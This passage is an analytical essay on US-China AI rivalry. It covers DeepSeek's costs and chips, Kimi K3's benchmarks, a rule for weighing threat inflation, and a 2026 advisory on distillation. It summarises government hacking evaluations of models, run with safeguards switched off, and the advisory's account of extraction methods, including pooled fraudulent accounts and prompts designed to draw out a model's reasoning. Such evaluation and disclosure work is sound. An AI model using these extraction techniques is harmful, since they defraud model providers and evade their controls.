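6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. Given the model's size and the reported number of training tokens, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion calculations per second. That is around a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large training run. Outsiders can check the model's size from its weights, but they can't verify the number of tokens.

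A later letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cites Nvidia's internal records for the same 2.788 million hours. The phrases it quotes from those records also appear word for word in DeepSeek's own paper, so Nvidia may have been repeating its customer's claim rather than independently confirming it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that even the true cost was not unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so matching the American models of about a year earlier should have cost three to four times less than they did. He thought V3 was worse than those models by a further factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few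 tens of millions.

Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, and his calculation depends on his guess about the trend. Patel and colleagues use the same fourfold rate, but they also credit DeepSeek with reaching that combination of cost and capability first. Amodei similarly concedes that no Chinese company had previously been the first to show the expected saving.

The size of DeepSeek's chip stock is the most disputed point. The 2,048 H800s it used for V3 were only part of that stock. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Some people publicly misstated this as 50,000 H100s, including Amodei, who made the mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay. The difference matters because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until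 October 2023 but has never been able to legally sell H100s there.

In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, according to the Taipei Times (2025). NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that three sources said DeepSeek had obtained some H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Nvidia said its own review had found only lawfully acquired H800s. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, testified to Congress that DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would mean confessing to a breach of US law. DeepSeek's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

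This part of the DeepSeek story most resembles Iraq, because the officials are unnamed, the suspect has a motive to lie and outsiders cannot check the claims. In February 2026 another official told Reuters, in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical traces. He may have had good evidence for the first claim, but the second could lead people to repeat the mistake made over Iraq of treating missing evidence as a sign of guilt. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that DeepSeek had many more chips than its paper mentions and could have acquired a good part of them legally. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of the older A100s in 2021, before there were any controls.

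Even people who had stopped underestimating China could miss DeepSeek. When Schmidt admitted on Bloomberg that he had been wrong about how far China lagged, he named Alibaba's Qwen and one other model as rivals to the best American ones, but not DeepSeek, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks such surprises are likely to recur because dozens of Chinese companies, including the food-delivery company Meituan, build competitive models.

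Specialists had noticed DeepSeek, though. Patel and colleagues had been writing about it for months. According to the House committee's letter, Nvidia's engineers were helping DeepSeek train more efficiently in 2024 and treated it as an ordinary customer.

### Overlooked, then overrated

On one reading of the episode, Americans underestimated China because they paid too little attention to public evidence. DeepSeek had published V3's design, scores and chip count a month before the market fell, and Amodei thought that V3, not R1, should have made people take notice. One of V3's main efficiency gains, a way of cutting the working memory a model needs when it answers, had already appeared in DeepSeek's previous model in May 2024. Before the Gulf War, by contrast, analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program because they hadn't detected most of it. More spying would have done little to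 prevent the DeepSeek surprise, but wider reading of technical papers might have.

The other reading is that R1 fitted the existing lag between Chinese and American models, and that people overreacted to it. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, which is about the average lag that Epoch AI later measured. CAISI's first published test of DeepSeek, in September 2025, also supports this reading. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 per cent less to use than V3.1 for similar performance, despite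 DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

The test cannot show how good R1 was when it came out, because the American models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months later. V3.1 is the fairer comparison, since it and GPT-5 both came out in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week the results were published, so even V3.1 was slightly out of date by then. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek had not stayed level with the frontier after January, but weaker evidence about whether it had ever been level.

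Each reading is right about a different group. The 2023 forecasters expected a gap of years, so a model less than a year behind surprised them. Many investors then took the same model as proof that the gap had closed and that chips had lost their value.

Washington's public language swung just as widely. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" and quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead closer to three months than 18. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". DeepSeek's models had not become that much worse in five months, but the committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, and Lutnick was praising the administration's AI policy.

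### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index with a score of 57, within 3 points of the leader. K3 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but behind the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks".

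Some Americans suspected that Moonshot had used distillation, training K3 on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. But Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told people not to dismiss K3's performance as the result of distillation. His view carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot.

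On 23 July the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills, which Moonshot had left out of its own list of scores. In one of their two tests, the public benchmark ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and tries to turn each into a working attack. K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

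K3 looks weaker when only complete attacks count. With credit for the earlier stages, it scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3's score of 0 out of 41 on complete attacks also doesn't prove that it can't complete one. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would fail all 41 times in about one such test in 20, though even that rate is far below the leaders' 49 per cent.

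The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best models. The network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would have got less help. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

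Chinese models do not always do worse on harder or more private tests than on familiar public ones. DeepSeek V4 did worse on held-out tests, but K3 did well on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work in which models use thousands of input files to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 on 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 1501. The ratings work as in chess, where a 31-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of the time. K3 was therefore very close to the best model on questions that Moonshot had never seen, although it took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so the skill a test measures matters more here than whether the test is held out.

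All of this came out within a week, before Moonshot had released K3's weights, because outsiders could already use the model. Correcting the Iraq Estimate took almost two years and required an invasion. The DeepSeek case was slower than K3's. Independent analysts had challenged the $6 million story by the end of January 2025, but the government published no test results until September. Corrections come this fast only for things outsiders can test. Almost two years after R1, people still dispute how many banned chips DeepSeek had.

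## Weighing threat inflation against complacency

A government often has to act before the evidence about a rival is complete. Threat inflation can lead it to respond to a threat that doesn't exist, and complacency can lead it to ignore a real one. The last two premises of the comparison with Iraq are that people who want a strong response favour alarming readings of the evidence, and that acting on a false alarm is very harmful. Even if both are true, threat inflation isn't necessarily the worse error, because missing a real threat is also harmful and some people benefit from reassuring readings.

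### A rule for choosing

Suppose that a threat is either real or not, and that a government must either respond or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, I the cost of an unneeded response and M the cost of a missed threat, each measured against what the right choice would have cost. Responding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)I. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The government should respond when

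pM > (1 − p)I, or equivalently p > I / (I + M).

Imagine an attack that would do 10 units of harm, and a response that costs 1 unit and prevents half the harm. If there is no threat, the response wastes 1 unit, so I = 1. If the threat is real, the country loses 6 units with the response and 10 without it, so M = 4. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, so the government should respond to a 30 per cent chance of attack even though the attack probably won't happen.

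The threshold is higher if the response is dangerous. Suppose responding would start an arms race that would not otherwise happen, raising I to 6. If a real threat means the race has already started, M stays at 4 and the threshold becomes 6 / (6 + 4), or 60 per cent. If the response would add the same danger even when the threat was real, M would fall too, and in this example no probability would justify responding.

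The harm that a wrong decision would do can affect how probable a threat must be before the government responds, but analysts must not let it affect the probability they report. Suppose analysts believe there is a 15 per cent chance of a threat, and the threshold for responding is 20 per cent. If they report 30 per cent because missing the threat would be terrible, the government will respond when it shouldn't. This counts the harm of a miss twice, because the threshold was already set as low as 20 per cent to allow for it. Fear of another surprise like the one in 1991 may have inflated the Iraq Estimate in this way. Analysts who report a lower probability than they believe because they dread an arms race make the same mistake in reverse.

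The rule is too simple in two ways. First, responses vary in scale, and each has its own threshold. Testing a rival's released models is cheap, so it makes sense even if a threat is unlikely, and the results may settle whether a more expensive response is worthwhile. An emergency weapons program needs much stronger evidence.

Second, the rule treats p as fixed, but a response can change what the rival does. If the United States starts a crash program, China may start one in reply, and American officials may then take the Chinese program as proof that they were right all along. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives an example of an unintended effect on a rival. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. The article accepts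 that the scientists were right to go ahead given how little they knew, but argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal.

### The case against alarm

In the late 1950s many American officials and experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Army and Navy dissented, with little effect. The supposed "missile gap" helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and served to justify a large American build-up.

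Analysts had seen only parts of the Soviet Union from the air, and had estimated missile numbers largely from what Soviet factories might be able to produce. From August 1960, American spy satellites photographed much more of the country, and analysts found far fewer launch sites than they had expected. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recalled that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted four Soviet missiles against about 40 American ones. The declassified Estimate of September 1961 gives a higher figure of 10 to 25 launchers, which still put the Soviets behind. The United States kept building missiles for years after its analysts corrected the numbers.

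In a 2004 article on the selling of the Iraq war, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann tried to explain why public debate, which ought to expose exaggerated threats, failed to do so. He thought it failed partly because the White House could choose which intelligence to release, and partly because presidents have special authority with the public on foreign policy. He also thought that the press and the opposition did too little to check the claims, and that the attacks of 11 September had made people readier to believe them. Control of information is a weaker explanation where a rival's AI models are public, since anyone can test them, but it still applies to claims about a rival's plans.

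The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the top recommendation of its 2024 report. AGI roughly means AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report's 793 pages. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that he had found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He argued that the commission had given no evidence that China was racing, not that China definitely wasn't.

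Benchmarks can't settle whether Helberg is right, because his claim is about intent. A strong Chinese model could come from a state crash program or from a company looking for customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reviews other evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only cautiously, as something to "explore". The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a large state-led effort would require.

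The published plans are weak evidence, since a government would leave a secret program out of them. The absence of pooling is better evidence, because taking that many chips from companies would be hard to hide. But the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Helberg's claim may therefore be truer of Chinese companies than of the Chinese state, though the companies have far less money to attempt it than their American competitors.

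Exaggerating the rival's progress could also make AI itself more dangerous. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and needs six months to test a new model properly. It can finish the tests and still release first. If it wrongly believes it is only two months ahead, it may cut four months of testing unnecessarily. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that in a neck-and-neck race companies would be tempted to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. It concludes that the United States should lengthen its lead. But companies act on what they believe about the race, so a false report that China is close would have the same effect.

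Lobbyists have cited competition with China to oppose safety rules. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring developers to test powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". There is less evidence that fear of China has changed how developers test their models. American companies also compete with one another, so they would feel much of the same pressure without Chinese competitors.

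### The case against complacency

A lead of a few months matters more if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

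An American lead gives defenders time to repair flaws before a rival has the same tool. Suppose a government believes it is 18 months ahead and spreads its repairs over that period. If the true lead is six months and the work proceeds at a steady pace, the government will have finished only a third of the repairs when the rival catches up.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an interview recorded soon after the release of Kimi K3. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, guessed about six months. Both figures fall within the range of the independent estimates. Chhabra added that even a constant lead becomes less reassuring as models improve, because a country that stays six months behind will still reach dangerous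 capabilities.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who advised calm in 2023, criticized Anthropic's May 2026 paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He disputes seven of its assumptions, the most important of which are about speed. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armed forces by 2028, and thinks a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that people have been predicting AGI within two years for as long as he has worked on the subject. His historical research found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

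Ding's history is good evidence that armies will not reorganise around AI in a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about hacking, where a small team could use a new model without reorganising anything. He answers that defenders gain from these models too, and he reads the Firefox work as a sign that many of its developer's systems were already fairly secure. That is less comforting for a hospital or water company with few engineers. The failed predictions are a reason to distrust forecasters, but they are weak evidence of how fast models are improving now.

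Ding and Anthropic disagree more about how much harm each error would do than about how far behind China is. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months is worth little, so M is small. The side effects of chip controls, such as pushing China to develop its own chip industry, would have time to grow, so I is large. If Anthropic is right about 2028, M is large and most of those side effects would come too late to matter.

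Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, under some conditions, adding competitors raises the risk at low levels of capability but lowers it at high ones. The model gives his doubt only limited support, because this result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage.

### Who gains from each error

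Companies have profited, or tried to profit, from alarm about China. According to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned about China while pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large military contracts.

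Other companies benefit when the threat seems smaller. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided", and it can sell more chips if Washington worries less about how China uses them. Officials and agencies responsible for the policy, such as Lutnick and CAISI, also have an interest in reporting a secure lead.

Some speakers need the threat to look serious and the lead to look safe. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI through distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted their abilities would hold up over time. Anthropic similarly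 calls chip controls "incredibly successful" while warning that China is close behind. Together, these claims support the company's campaign for tighter controls, though they may also be true.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Baker said in the same interview that Chinese researchers would have very capable models even without distillation, although her company campaigns against unauthorised distillation.

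### The distillation advisory as a live test

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' joint advisory was unusually specific. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it listed the models and abilities that each company wanted to copy. It also described the methods, which included pooled accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its reasoning.

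Some of the conclusions went further than this evidence.

| Claim | Support in the advisory | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six companies extracted American models' outputs on a large scale | Detailed lists of targets and methods | Outsiders cannot inspect the American companies' account records |
| Distillation is the "core" of their development strategy | The scale and organisation of the campaigns | The amount of copying does not show how much it improved the models |
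| The Chinese government was probably aware | No direct evidence | Awareness is an inference, and is not the same as direction |
| DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data | DeepSeek's own technical report | The agencies gave no independent estimate of the cost |

The dates also complicate the last claim, because the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted include GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than seven months after the original V3. Data from GPT-5 may have helped later versions, but it cannot have contributed to the original V3, whose cost the agencies were disputing. DeepSeek also allegedly targeted older GPT-4 models, and data from those could have contributed to the original V3.

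The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. There is little serious doubt that distillation happens in China. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found distillation in mainstream industrial use. In one project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to use American models for it.

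The serious dispute is over how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be about 18 months without it. If so, distillation has shortened the lead by nine to 12 months, which is more than most estimates of the remaining gap. But nobody can observe what the lead would be without distillation.

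Before the advisory came out, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert had argued for a much smaller effect in *How distillation is used today*. He thinks distillation helps mainly early in refining a model, when developers train it to imitate good answers to roughly a million prompts. Long rounds of reinforcement learning follow, and as developers have expanded that stage, imitation has come to account for a smaller share of a model's ability. The strongest model is also often not the best one to imitate.

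Just Security, citing Anthropic's February figures, reports that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If the exchanges were suitable, that could be enough data to cover Lambert's early stage several times over, but it doesn't show how much the finished models gained.

Lambert and the agencies disagree about Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed Claude Fable 5 among the models Moonshot distilled to train its Kimi models, and SecureWorld's account ties Fable 5 specifically to K3. Lambert thought Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little more than five weeks to collect the data and use it. Moonshot could have extracted data from Fable 5, as the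 agencies allege, without gaining much from it in time for K3.

The advisory could encourage either error. Readers may exaggerate the Chinese government's part in the campaigns, or they may assume that Chinese companies would fall far behind without access to American models. The investor Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected, expects only a temporary setback for some of them. If distillation is the main reason the lag is small, blocking it effectively should increase the lag on held-out tests over the next few releases. If the lag barely changes, officials who were counting on an 18-month lead will have been complacent.
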